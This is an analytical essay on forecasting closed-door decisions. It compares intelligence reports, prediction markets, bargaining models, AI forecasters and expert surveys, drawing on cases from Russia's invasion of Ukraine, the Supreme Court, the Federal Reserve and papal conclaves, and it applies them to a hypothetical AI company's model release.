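Analysts spend most of their time writing reports, which seldom state probabilities as numbers. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, extracted 99 forecasts from 41 well-regarded US reports. They had five experienced analysts read the reports and estimate the probability each forecast implied, then compared these estimates with prices on the classified market. The average absolute gap between forecast and outcome was 0.416 for the reports and 0.302 for the market.

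The reports overestimated how much would happen. Of 24 events that they seemed to give around a 70% chance, only eight occurred. But readers often disagreed about what a report meant. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, their estimates of the probability implied by the report differed by at least 50 percentage points.

Mandel (2019) argued in *Too soon to tell* that the readers' own opinions had influenced their estimates. The readers had also made their own forecasts before opening the reports. Those forecasts, made without help from a crowd, had a Brier score of 0.194, practically the same as the market's 0.188, while their readings of the reports scored 0.252.

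Everyone in that study had access to secrets, so we can't tell from the market's win whether secrets help. More relevantly, the readers' own forecasts improved from a score of 0.194 to 0.150 after they read the reports, which suggests that the reports contained useful information. The evidence is weak, though, because 113 individual forecasts got better and 91 got worse, a split that chance could explain.

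Some readers learned from a report while rejecting its conclusion. One started with a forecast of 60%, thought the report implied 75%, and ended at 25%. Readers moved their forecasts away from a report's conclusion 37 times, and 32 of those changes made the forecasts more accurate.

Canadian analysts have a better record. *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Yirka, 2014) describes a 2014 study in which David Mandel and Alan Barnes, a former intelligence official, scored 1,514 forecasts by two government teams that covered the Middle East and Africa. For *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes gathered 3,622 forecasts, 2,013 of which used words such as "likely" that they could convert into numbers. The analysts were very well calibrated and good at telling what would happen from what would not. Their main fault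 was underconfidence.

But no outsiders answered the Canadian questions, so we can't tell how much of this accuracy came from secret information. The questions may also have been easier than Stastny and Lehner's, which the two thought were unusually hard. The Canadian forecasters were better calibrated on easy questions.

### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

In the winter of 2021–22, many people were trying to forecast whether Vladimir Putin would decide to invade Ukraine. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, asked whether Russia would invade in 2022. The forecasts in this table come from Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022).

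| Date | Crowd's forecast | Squared error | Recent public news |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 12 | 35% | 0.42 | US intelligence warns of a Russian plan to attack |
| January 18 | 52% | 0.23 | Talks between Russia and the West end without agreement |
| February 12 | 65% | 0.12 | US tells its citizens to leave Ukraine at once |
| February 19 | 75% | 0.06 | President Biden says Putin has decided to attack |
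| February 22 | 89% | 0.01 | Putin orders troops into eastern Ukraine |

By the time Russia invaded on February 24, the crowd had thought an invasion more likely than not for five weeks. A separate crowd of 174 people gave a final forecast of 89% on a stricter question, which required at least 50,000 Russian troops to enter Ukraine, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021).

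Giving more weight to forecasters with good track records made the forecast less accurate. In the week before the invasion, the Metaculus forecast that does this stood at 65%, while the plain median was 79%. Forecasters who had done well on earlier questions had apparently learned to be careful about dramatic predictions, which is usually wise.

Scholars of international relations answered a similar question in a poll that opened on December 16. Of 362 respondents, 56% said that Russia would use military force against Ukraine within a year, 20% said it would not and 24% did not know. Specialists on the region split 60%, 20% and 20%. Marginal Revolution's *Data on IR scholars and their views on Russia/Ukraine* argues that the scholars lagged behind well-informed newspaper readers, and that even a small operation would have counted as a yes.

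Comparing the 56% with Metaculus's 35% doesn't show that the scholars forecast better, because the 56% is a share of votes, not a probability. A scholar who put the chance at 55% would have voted the same way as one who put it at 99%.

Many prominent experts thought a full invasion of Ukraine unlikely because it would be irrational. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation* (Driedger and Polianskii, 2023) reviewed their published arguments. Most reasoned that the Russian government would hold back because it could see that an invasion would lead to a long war, sanctions and isolation. They were right about these consequences, but Putin was more willing to take risks than they assumed, and he seems to have expected an easier war and a weaker Western response. The more successful forecasters considered several causes and stated their assumptions, much like Tetlock's foxes.

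Even a source close to the Russian leadership might have missed this. Western officials reported that prominent Russian security advisers were startled to hear what Putin had been telling foreigners. An insider could have known the troop movements in detail and still misjudged Putin.

Some outsiders were right about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In *Caught off guard?*, Michaels (2024) reviewed what selected researchers at German think tanks and universities had published before the war and found a steady flow of timely and accurate warnings. Germany's foreign intelligence service warned later than its allies, and its chief arrived in Kyiv for talks on the evening before the invasion.

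### What the released intelligence added

Commercial satellites had photographed the Russian troops, so the public already knew that an invasion was possible. The US government added evidence about Russia's plans and intentions. On December 3 The Washington Post reported an intelligence finding that Russia was planning an offensive with 175,000 troops, and a week later RAND included the figure in its question to forecasters. In terms of the earlier formula, the government had moved part of the secret signal S into F, the evidence available to the pool.

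The pool didn't fully believe Washington's disclosures. Metaculus was still at 35% nine days after the story. The odds rose from 1.9:1 to 3:1 between February 12 and 19, the week Biden said he was convinced that Putin had made up his mind. A forecaster who was sure that Washington had seen a final order would have gone much higher. But the US government kept its sources secret, and people remembered its mistake about Iraq's weapons. At least one German official Michaels interviewed had also taken the disclosures "with a pinch of salt" because their source was unknown.

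It is impossible to say how much of the crowd's rise from 35% to 89% came from the disclosures, because anyone with an internet connection could also follow the troops moving into attack positions and the embassies leaving Kyiv.

One invasion cannot show that either released intelligence or Metaculus is generally reliable. The December forecast of 35% may have been sensible given the public evidence. Russia had massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and then pulled many of them back, so a forecast of 90% then would have scored badly. Judging the warnings would require a list of every time a government released secret evidence of another's plans, including the false alarms. American officials were right that Putin would invade, but they badly overestimated how well the Russian army would fight.

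### A model of bargaining

The experts who thought the invasion irrational were treating Russia as one actor weighing costs. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has spent decades forecasting political decisions with a model that has many actors, who push each other toward a result. In outline, it works like this:

1. Put the possible outcomes on a scale, say from 0 to 100. Ask experts for each actor's position on the scale, its power, and its salience, meaning how much it cares about this issue compared with others.
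2. Multiply power by salience to get each actor's weight. The weighted median position is the first forecast.
3. For every pair of actors, estimate the chance that one could make the other give way, based on whom everyone else would support.
4. Calculate whether each actor expects to gain by challenging the other, allowing for its appetite for risk. Depending on the answers, the two fight, compromise or leave things alone, or one gives in.
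5. Move the actors who have given ground, find the new median, and repeat until another round would change little.

An invented dispute over Heron shows the arithmetic. Here 0 means a complete ban and 100 means no restrictions.

| | Position | Power | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | 20 | 90 | 0.8 | 72 |
| Intelligence agencies | 40 | 70 | 0.6 | 42 |
| White House | 60 | 100 | 0.4 | 40 |
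| Northgate | 100 | 50 | 1.0 | 50 |

The weights add up to 204, and the halfway point falls among the intelligence agencies, so the first forecast is 40, a fairly tight set of restrictions. If the Commerce Department challenges Northgate, the agencies are 40 points closer to the department and will support it, while the White House is equally far from both. Multiplying each weight by the strength of that actor's preference gives Commerce a chance of

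(72 × 80 + 42 × 40) / (72 × 80 + 42 × 40 + 50 × 80) ≈ 0.65.

With the same amount at stake on both sides, Commerce should press its case and Northgate would do well to offer a compromise.

The forecast is sensitive to facts that outsiders have to guess. If the president cares a great deal about Heron, so that the White House's salience is 0.9 instead of 0.4, the first forecast rises from 40 to 60. The president's aides would know which salience figure is closer, but outsiders can't calculate it from the formula.

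Supporters often say the model is right about 90% of the time. The figure comes from Stanley Feder, a CIA officer who described the agency's experience with a version of the model. By his account, the agency's conventional analysis was also right about 90% of the time, but the model predicted the exact outcome about twice as often. Bueno de Mesquita's best-known success is a 1984 article predicting that Ali Khamenei and Akbar Rafsanjani would lead Iran after Ayatollah Khomeini. They became supreme leader and president after Khomeini died five years later.

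Critics object that hardly anyone can check the record. Many of the forecasts were for the CIA or private clients, the full software was not public, and there is no complete list of predictions he registered in advance. Judging a forecast "right" is also a looser standard than a Brier score. The inputs come from experts on the dispute, who may already have known the answer.

A more open test gave less impressive results. *The European Union Decides*, a 2006 book by Robert Thomson and colleagues, compared rival models on about 160 disputed points in EU legislation. A simple average of the actors' positions, weighted by power and salience, did at least as well as more elaborate models of bargaining. For Heron that average is about 52. An organizer who can get decent estimates of the inputs should probably start with this average.

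### AI forecasters

AI systems can now read far more public evidence about a government than any human forecaster can. In October 2025, superforecasters still had a modest lead over AI systems on ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasting, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger. By July 2026 they had lost that lead, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which ranked a system from Cassi AI first and found that systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

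Half of the benchmark's questions extend data series such as stock prices. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and each of those questions comes with the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, August 2026) calculates how much that price helps a forecaster. A perfect score on this index is 100.

| Forecaster, market questions only | Score |
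|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Anyone who copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| Benchmark's own basic AI models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The same models, without the price | 51.5 |
| Always answering 50% | 50 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did demonstrably worse than copying the market, and none did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The basic models' scores show how much of an AI forecast can come from human forecasters. A model that copies a market on Heron will lack any private information that the traders lack.

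The superforecasters' score also has problems, because it rests on a single round in July 2024, when they worked largely alone. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that its forecasters normally discuss questions and update their answers. The company has a commercial interest in defending them, but the institute also acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for fall 2026.

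Metaculus runs live contests between AI systems and its best human forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that the humans won all four quarterly comparisons between mid-2024 and mid-2025, although one win could have been chance. The gap has since narrowed. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated that the best systems would score about 31 on Metaculus's scale, against 36 for top professionals. That estimate extrapolates a trend and adds a bonus for specialized software. The questions behind it are mostly geopolitical, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, so they are more relevant to governments than questions about stock prices would be.

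Some evidence suggests that AI systems forecast decisions less well than trends. They matched superforecasters on ForecastBench's data-series questions in May 2026, and 17 entries were ahead by July. Only Cassi's system and one anonymous entry were ahead on market questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a February 2026 survey in which many experts also thought that AI did well where data were plentiful but struggled with geopolitical judgment where data were sparse.

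Market questions are a poor substitute for questions about decisions. One was about whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, and another was about whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares AI forecasts with those of political experts on the same events, but it covers only six. ForecastBench publishes its questions and forecasts, so somebody could label the questions a single leader could settle and score them separately. With enough of these questions, the scores would also show whether the human forecasters had any advantage on them.

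## Courts, central banks and the conclave

The US Supreme Court, the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee and the cardinals who elect a pope all deliberate in private, and none of their members publishes odds on what they will do. In *Forecasting the Outcome of Closed-Door Decisions*, Vaughan Williams and Paton (2015) use "closed-door" for decisions that a few people make with at least some secrecy. Outsiders predict some of these three bodies much better than others. The better methods get about three-quarters of Supreme Court cases right, and traders almost always know what the Fed will decide by the day of the decision, but the last two papal elections surprised nearly everyone who bet on them.

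### The Supreme Court

*The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004) compared the predictions of a statistical model with those of legal experts for the Court's term that began in October 2002. Before oral argument in each case, the model and the experts predicted whether the Court would affirm or reverse the lower court's decision. The 83 experts were academics and appellate lawyers, and 38 of them had clerked for a justice. They predicted cases in their own fields and could use any information they liked.

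The model used six facts about each case:

- which lower court it came from
- the area of law
- the kind of party appealing (an employer, say, or the federal government)
- the kind of party on the other side
- whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative
- whether the appealing party called a law or practice unconstitutional

The same nine justices had already decided 628 cases together. The researchers used those cases to build classification trees, chains of simple questions that end in a predicted vote. The tree for Justice Sandra Day O'Connor predicted that she would vote to reverse if the lower court's ruling was liberal. Two cases about affirmative action at the University of Michigan had identical inputs in the model, so it predicted the same vote from her in both and was right in only one.

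The results come from the same team's shorter account, Martin, Quinn and colleagues (2004), in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*.

| Share of correct predictions | Model | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Case outcomes | 75.0% | 59.1% |
| Individual justices' votes | 66.7% | 67.9% |

The experts did slightly better on votes and much worse on cases because they were worst at predicting O'Connor, who often cast the deciding vote. They were best on the most liberal and most conservative justices, whose votes seldom changed the outcome. Forecasts about Northgate could easily go wrong in the same way. A forecaster who knows what the heads of safety and sales want will still be wrong about Heron if she misjudges the chief executive, who has to choose between them.

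The model's win is less decisive than it looks. The majority of experts was right in 40 cases and wrong in 21, and the experts split evenly in the other seven. Chance could explain the gap that remains when their forecasts are combined this way. There were only 68 cases, so the model's 75% has a margin of error of about ten points. The experts also did better than the model on narrow procedural questions. In a dispute over whether an employer could move a lawsuit to federal court, all three experts correctly predicted that the Court would affirm by 9–0, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal.

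Lawyers have a cruder rule, which is to always guess "reverse". *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017) reports that the Court reversed in 63% of cases over 35 terms. In a typical term, an expert who was right 59% of the time would have done better by following this rule.

Katz and colleagues studied FantasySCOTUS, an online contest in which 7,284 people predicted the justices' votes in 425 cases between 2011 and 2017. They tried 277,201 ways of choosing and weighting the participants, using only what was known before each decision.

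| Method | Cases right |
|---|---|
| Always guess "reverse" | 64.6% |
| Majority of all participants | 66.4% |
| Follow whoever has the best record over at least five cases | 72.8% |
| Average of all the methods tried | about 74% |
| Best of all the methods tried | 80.8% |

The often-quoted 80.8% comes from a method that the researchers could identify as the best only after seeing how all the methods had scored. Someone who picked a reasonable method in 2011 should have expected a figure closer to 74%. Participants could also revise their predictions until the day before a decision, after hearing the justices question the lawyers, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2002.

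The crowd as a whole barely beat the crude rule, and nearly all the improvement came from picking good forecasters. Picking them works for the Court because it decides 60 to 90 cases a year, with up to nine votes in each, so a diligent participant can have hundreds of scored predictions after one term. There are far too few past questions about Northgate to identify good forecasters this way.

A long record also makes the base rate reliable. With 628 cases, the standard error on a 63% reversal rate is about two percentage points. With 12 past decisions by an AI company, it would be 14 points, even if the company's leaders, products and rivals had stayed the same.

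### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve's committee meets on a published schedule to set a target range for the rate at which banks lend to each other overnight, and it usually moves the range in steps of 0.25 percentage points. Traders can bet on this rate with futures. Subtracting the price of a month's contract from 100 gives the average rate they expect that month. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, works through the meeting of September 21, 2022:

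1. October had no meeting, and its contract cost 96.94, so traders expected a rate of 3.06% once the September meeting was over.
2. The September contract cost 97.4475, for an average of 2.5525% over 21 days before the decision and nine days after it.
3. The rate before the meeting was therefore (2.5525 − 0.3 × 3.06) / 0.7 = 2.335%.
4. The expected rise was 3.06 − 2.335 = 0.725 points, or 2.9 steps of 0.25.

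If the only possibilities are two or three steps, an average of 2.9 means a 90% chance of three steps and a 10% chance of two. The Fed raised the range by three steps.

Subtracting one event contract's price from another's gives the probability of a particular rate range. In July 2025, a Kalshi contract that paid if the top of the Federal Reserve's target range was above 4% after the December meeting last traded at 40 cents, and one for above 4.25% at 22 cents. The difference gives an 18% chance that the range would be 4% to 4.25%. A set of event contracts can cover all the possible outcomes, while futures can't separate more than two without further assumptions.

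*Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026), compares these prices with every decision since 2022. The outcome that Kalshi's traders thought most likely the day before a meeting always happened. But there were only about 30 meetings, and few people were in doubt about most of them. Futures were off by an average of just 0.01 percentage points. Kalshi's advantage over them came from a single meeting, in September 2024, when traders were unsure whether to expect a cut of 0.25 or 0.5 points and leaned correctly toward the larger.

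Roughly 150 days before a Federal Reserve meeting, Kalshi was about as accurate as the professional forecasters the New York Fed surveys. At that point the committee doesn't know what it will do either, because it hasn't seen the inflation and employment figures it will react to.

The near-perfect record just before meetings owes a lot to the Fed, which has mostly wanted traders to guess right. Officials give speeches, publish their own projections for interest rates and used to hint at their next move in the statement after each meeting. Ahead of the July 2025 meeting, remarks by two Fed governors raised the odds of a cut on Kalshi to 25%. A strong jobs report then pushed the odds of no change above 90%, and the Fed left rates unchanged. Officials can correct traders who have the wrong idea as a meeting approaches, so the committee is partly inside the forecasting pool even though it doesn't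 trade.

The Fed has not always been so helpful to forecasters. In February 1994 it issued its first post-meeting statement, to announce its first rate rise in five years. The news surprised investors, and the Dow Jones index of US shares fell 2.4% that day, according to Rugaber (2026), in *Warsh's gamble*.

In June 2026 the new Fed chair, Kevin Warsh, began giving forecasters less guidance. Rugaber reports that Warsh cut the Fed's statement from 341 words to 132 and left out any hint about future moves, because he thought markets had come to rely too much on such guidance. The change is a rare chance to see what happens when a decision-maker tells forecasters less.

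Forecasters have coped so far. EconoTimes' *Fed Decision Nears as Markets Price a Hold and December Hike* (2026) reports that the Fed's committee voted 12–0 in September to raise rates by a quarter point. The economist Robin Brooks writes that everyone had expected the rise, although he misjudged how determined the Fed would sound about fighting inflation. EconoTimes' *Markets Price 94.6% Chance of a 25-Basis-Point Fed Hike Dec. 9* (2026) reports that on December 4, futures implied a 94.6% chance of another quarter-point rise on December 9.

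That is only a handful of meetings, and forecasters still have plenty of signals. The economic data are public, and Fortune (2026) reported that eighteen officials still submitted projections in June, with only Warsh abstaining. Brooks (2026), in *How Will Markets Trade the Fed?*, even draws on a phone call that President Trump mentioned publicly, in which Warsh told him that the economy was in great shape. A harder test will come when the committee is split and the data are ambiguous.

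### The conclave

On May 8, 2025, the cardinals elected Robert Prevost, who became Pope Leo XIV. According to Silver Bulletin's *Why didn't anyone predict the American pope?*, people bet about $30 million on the election on Polymarket alone, and the market gave Prevost a 1% to 2% chance. Its author, Nate Silver, advises Polymarket. The leading candidates, Pietro Parolin and Luis Antonio Tagle, each had at most about a 30% chance when the conclave began. CNN found one user who made a profit of $63,683 from a little over $1,000.

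Prevost's election does not show that the prices were badly wrong. Suppose a perfectly calibrated market gives two favorites 30% and 20%, and 25 other cardinals 2% each. Half of all such conclaves will elect somebody with a 2% price. Prevost's chance of winning may have been tiny, even though the chance that some long shot would win was large. His price was also a little higher than the 0.8% he would have had if all of the more than 130 cardinals had been equally likely to win.

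A better check is whether favorites win about as often as their prices imply. Vaughan Williams and Paton collected betting odds on papal conclaves going back to 1503. The table converts some of these odds to probabilities and adds the 2025 conclave.

| Conclave | Betting favorite | Implied chance | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1503 | Piccolomini | 23% | Piccolomini |
| 1521 | Medici | 20% | Adrian of Utrecht |
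| 1549–50 | Pole | 49% | Del Monte |
| 1590 (second) | Paleotti | 70% | Sfondrato |
| 1958 | Roncalli | 33% | Roncalli |
| 1978 (first) | Pignedoli | 29% | Luciani |
| 2005 | Ratzinger | 25% | Ratzinger |
| 2025 | Parolin | 30% | Prevost |

The favorites' implied chances add up to 2.8 expected wins, and three favorites won. (The favorites also lost in 2013, to a man who was 15th in the betting according to Axios' *Papal betting markets put their money on the next Pope*.) The comparison is rough because the odds come from different stages of each conclave and bookmakers' odds include a profit margin, but it gives no sign that papal betting is wildly overconfident.

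Conclaves are so rare that it is hard to tell whether betting markets on them are well calibrated. If favorites priced at 30% really won only 15% of the time, it would take about 50 conclaves to have a good chance of noticing, and conclaves come once every decade or two. Bettors, too, hardly ever find out whether their methods work. The economist Eric Zitzewitz told CNN that he would expect these markets to be among the least well calibrated for that reason, and because cardinals don't publish tell-all memoirs.

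Some of the bettors' reasoning was weak. One Kalshi user quoted by To Vima bet on two African cardinals because it felt like "that kind of cultural moment". Silver suspects a feedback loop in which journalists name front-runners, traders bet on them, and journalists then cite the prices. When white smoke appeared on the second day, Parolin's odds rose sharply, presumably because traders thought a quick decision favored a front-runner. If a quick decision was twice as likely with Parolin as with anyone else, his chance should have risen from 30% to about 46%. But that inference holds only if the bettors' front-runner was also the cardinals', and the smoke was no evidence of that.

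Before the first ballot, even the cardinals don't know whom they will elect, so having one in the forecasting pool might have helped only a little. After each ballot, only the people in the room know the count, and that count is very useful for forecasting. Vaughan Williams and Paton cite an analysis of seven conclaves, from 1914 to 1978, which found that cardinals who were gaining votes tended to keep gaining them.

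In the sixteenth century, bettors could buy inside information about papal conclaves. The Venetian ambassador reported in 1549 that cardinals' attendants were partnering with Rome's merchants on bets. During the second conclave of 1590, two cardinals are said to have secretly agreed to back Niccolò Sfondrato and then made fortunes by betting on him at 10 to 1 the day before his election. Sfondrato, as Pope Gregory XIV, banned betting on papal elections the next year.

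A leak improves a pool's forecast only if the pool believes it. On the morning of March 13, 2013, the Italian newspaper La Stampa correctly named five cardinals who were leading in the secret ballots, including Jorge Bergoglio, whom bettors had given little chance. Three hours later it cut the list to three, with Bergoglio still on it. On Betfair, a British betting exchange, his price barely moved until The Guardian repeated the story. Even then, the largest bet on him in the next three hours was £69. By that evening he had been elected pope and had become Francis. Betfair didn't accept bets from Italy, which may have kept out the people best able to judge the report.

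### Releases, pauses and export orders

Four features seem to account for most of the difference between these bodies, and they also apply to decisions about AI.

| | Past decisions | Deliberate signals | Leaks | Options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 60 to 90 a year | Questions to lawyers | Rare | Two |
| Federal Reserve | Eight scheduled meetings a year | Speeches, projections | Rare | Usually two or three |
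| Conclave | One every decade or two | None | Once common, now rare | Over 130 |
| Model release | Several a year at a large developer | Previews, executives' hints | Fairly common | Date, name, who gets access |
| Training pause | Almost none | Safety commitments | Hard to judge | Start, length, which models |
| Export order | Very few on AI models | Sometimes none | Occasional | Which models, which users, when |

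Three bodies that differ in several ways at once are too few to show exactly how much each feature contributes to predictability. The Fed's history suggests that signals matter a great deal in the last days before a decision, since traders in 1994 had a long record to study and were still surprised.

The number of options depends partly on how the question is worded. Hours before John McCain named Sarah Palin as his running mate in 2008, a betting market gave Tim Pawlenty a 75% chance and Palin almost none. In 2005 traders gave Edith Clement an 80% chance of being nominated to the Supreme Court, and they barely considered John Roberts, who got the nomination, until about two hours before the announcement. In each case, one person was choosing from a long list. It would have been much easier to forecast whether the Supreme Court nominee would be a sitting judge. Similarly, traders did far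 better at forecasting whether Anthropic would release any Mythos-class model than whether it would use the Mythos name.

Model releases are probably the most predictable of the three AI decisions. Months ahead, a forecaster can predict Heron's release roughly as the trees predicted Supreme Court decisions, from how long Northgate usually waits between models and what it does when a rival launches first. In the last week, the release should be more like a Fed meeting, because Northgate has to prepare customers and brief partners, and some of them talk. But Northgate wants its customers ready and its competitors unprepared, so unlike a Fed official, it has no reason to correct a wrong price and may prefer to leave it wrong.

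Forecasting a training pause is more like forecasting a conclave than a court ruling or an interest rate decision, because there is almost no record to learn from. A company's safety commitments are a much weaker signal than a central banker's speech, since the company can rewrite the commitments and decides for itself whether their conditions have been met. Unlike the result of a conclave, a pause may never be announced. Northgate could stop training a model for six weeks without telling anyone, and a question about the pause might then resolve "no" even though it had happened. A forecaster should therefore estimate separately the chance of a pause and the chance that the public would hear of it if it happened. If these are 20% and 50%, the forecast for the question is 10%.

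Export orders have the fewest features that help forecasters. A government that plans to restrict a model has good reason not to warn the company, which might rush to release it first, and Anthropic's weeks of testing with officials gave no hint of the June directive. Precedents are also scarce. If there has been one such order in the past 24 months, dividing one by 24 gives a 4% chance for the coming month. A standard correction for small samples, which adds one imaginary month with an order and one without, gives 2/26, or 8%. The record is too short to show which estimate is better, and by the time a third or fourth order settles the question, different officials may be making the decision.

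## Surveys of AI experts on what companies and governments will do

There are almost no past orders or pauses to learn from, so the obvious alternative is to ask people who follow AI for a living. The most ambitious survey of this kind is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. About once a month, the institute sends the panel five or six questions, and it plans to continue for at least three years. The panelists know far more about AI than the average member of a forecasting site, but very few have the authority to release a model, and probably none has the authority to ban one.

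### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how LEAP's organizers sought the experts policymakers would be most inclined to consult. The organizers found computer scientists and economists mainly through citation counts and conferences. They found industry staff through the published credits of leading models and at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million. They found policy researchers on think tanks' staff pages. They also invited the people on TIME magazine's 2023 and 2024 lists of the most influential people in AI.

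| Group | Candidates | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| All | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

The table sorts people by how the organizers found them. A second count, by current job, includes 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 in policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 in industry and 68 economists. By either count, fewer than one in ten candidates took part. People in industry are the most likely to have private information, and they were the hardest to recruit. Only 20 of the 339 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

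The institute pays experts about $167 per survey, plus prizes for accuracy, and the median expert spends 44 minutes on each survey. That is fair pay for a think-tank researcher, but it is unlikely to persuade Northgate's chief executive to take part. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also participate. For most questions, the institute reports each group's median answer, after reweighting the responses from the experts and the public.

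### What reweighting can fix

People who answer a survey may differ from those who don't, a problem called non-response bias. Among LEAP's respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff of leading AI labs made up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who answered.

The institute corrects for this with a standard polling method called raking, which adjusts respondents' weights one trait at a time. To bring lab staff from 8% up to 18%, it would multiply their weights by 18/8, or 2.25, and everyone else's by 82/92, or 0.89. This changes the balance of ages, so the institute next adjusts for age, then for gender, continent and so on, and repeats the process until every share is close to its target. In LEAP's first survey, raking raised the share of lab staff to 16% and cut the share of effective altruists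 to 12%, but the main results barely changed.

Raking assumes that people who share the same traits would give similar answers whether or not they took part. Suppose the organizers invite 100 Northgate engineers, ten of whom know that the company has set a release date for Heron. All ten decline because their contracts forbid them to discuss it. Nine of the other 90 answer, and each gives Heron a 50% chance of release by April 1. Raking can weight these nine answers to represent all 100 engineers, but the weighted average will still be 50%.

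Weighting can do even less about people the organizers never tried to recruit, since there is nobody to give extra weight to. LEAP has no category for ministers or for officials who could sign an order, and its policy group is made up of researchers. TIME's lists include some chief executives and politicians, and 12 of the 173 people on them joined the panel. But even if all 12 were running companies, they would be too few on a panel of 339 to move the median much.

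China's decision-makers are also missing. The organizers looked for staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the weighting aims to give experts living in Asia 14% of the total, but none of the four groups covers the Chinese agencies that regulate those companies. This gap matters a great deal for forecasting whether Chinese developers will keep publishing their models, but little for forecasting US or EU decisions.

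### How much the missing answers could matter

The economist Charles Manski popularized a way to handle missing answers without guessing why they are missing: calculate the result under the most extreme answers possible. Suppose a survey fails to reach 20% of its target group, and the other 80% give an average forecast of 50%. If the missing people would all have said 0%, the whole group's average is 0.8 × 50% = 40%. If they would all have said 100%, it is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 100% = 60%. The true average must therefore lie between 40% and 60%.

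In general, if a share u is missing and the rest average x, the group's average lies between

(1 − u)x and (1 − u)x + u.

The width of the range equals the share missing. With 93% of LEAP's candidates missing and an average of 50% among the rest, the range runs from 3.5% to 96.5%.

Missing answers are a worse problem for medians, because once more than half the group is missing, the median could be anything. Even if only a third were missing, it could lie anywhere between the respondents' lower and upper quartiles. LEAP asked experts for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of them put it below 30% and another quarter put it above 81%, so if a third of the group had not answered, the whole group's median could be anywhere between those two figures.

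It is implausible that all 3,700 experts who did not respond would have answered 0%. If their average answer differs from the respondents' by at most ten percentage points, the average for the whole group is within about nine points of the reported one. An assumption like this has some support. Murphy and colleagues found that computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers seldom differ significantly in their forecasts, and the reweighting made little difference. The reported medians probably summarize AI experts' views reasonably well.

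However, these bounds apply only to opinion within the group, not to the chance of the event itself. Suppose all 4,013 candidates answer, leaving no uncertainty about their opinion, and their average is exactly 50%. Ten officials who are not on the list have already drafted the order and are certain it will go out. Adding them to the survey would raise the average to only 50.1%. A survey can therefore represent its target group almost perfectly and still lack the ten answers a forecaster most needs, which is a reason to question such people separately.

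The small differences between LEAP's groups may have a similar explanation. If employees of AI companies were using private information, we might expect their forecasts to differ more from the other groups'. Perhaps they can't use it, or perhaps it helps little with questions about 2030 and 2040, which make up much of the survey.

### Other surveys

The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024), has 2,778 respondents, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 15% of the people contacted responded, which is higher than LEAP's rate but still leaves worst-case bounds 85 percentage points wide. The survey asks how soon a well-funded lab could build a system to do a given task if it chose to, and tells respondents to ignore whether a lab would. That is a sensible way to ask about technical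 progress, but the answers are not forecasts of what any company will do.

The Forecasting Research Institute has also surveyed economists, along with a group that included AI-company employees, about AI's effects on the economy. The main questions were about growth and employment. No single employer's decision affects these much, so the absence of chief executives among the respondents is less of a problem.

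*CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, by Brandt and Segal, is mainly about governments. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts about the world in 2035. More than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5% thought domestic regulators and courts would keep pace with the technology. More than 70% said a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change.

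Like the scholars' votes on Ukraine, these figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities. Brandt and Segal give no response rate, so we can't calculate bounds. Most foreign policy experts neither build AI nor regulate it, so they are somewhat removed from both sides of the decision.

### A question about restricting releases

In its ninth survey, LEAP asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, a decision that depends almost entirely on a few officials. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 25% chance of this by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030. Their agreement adds only a little confidence in that forecast, because both groups were working from the same public evidence.

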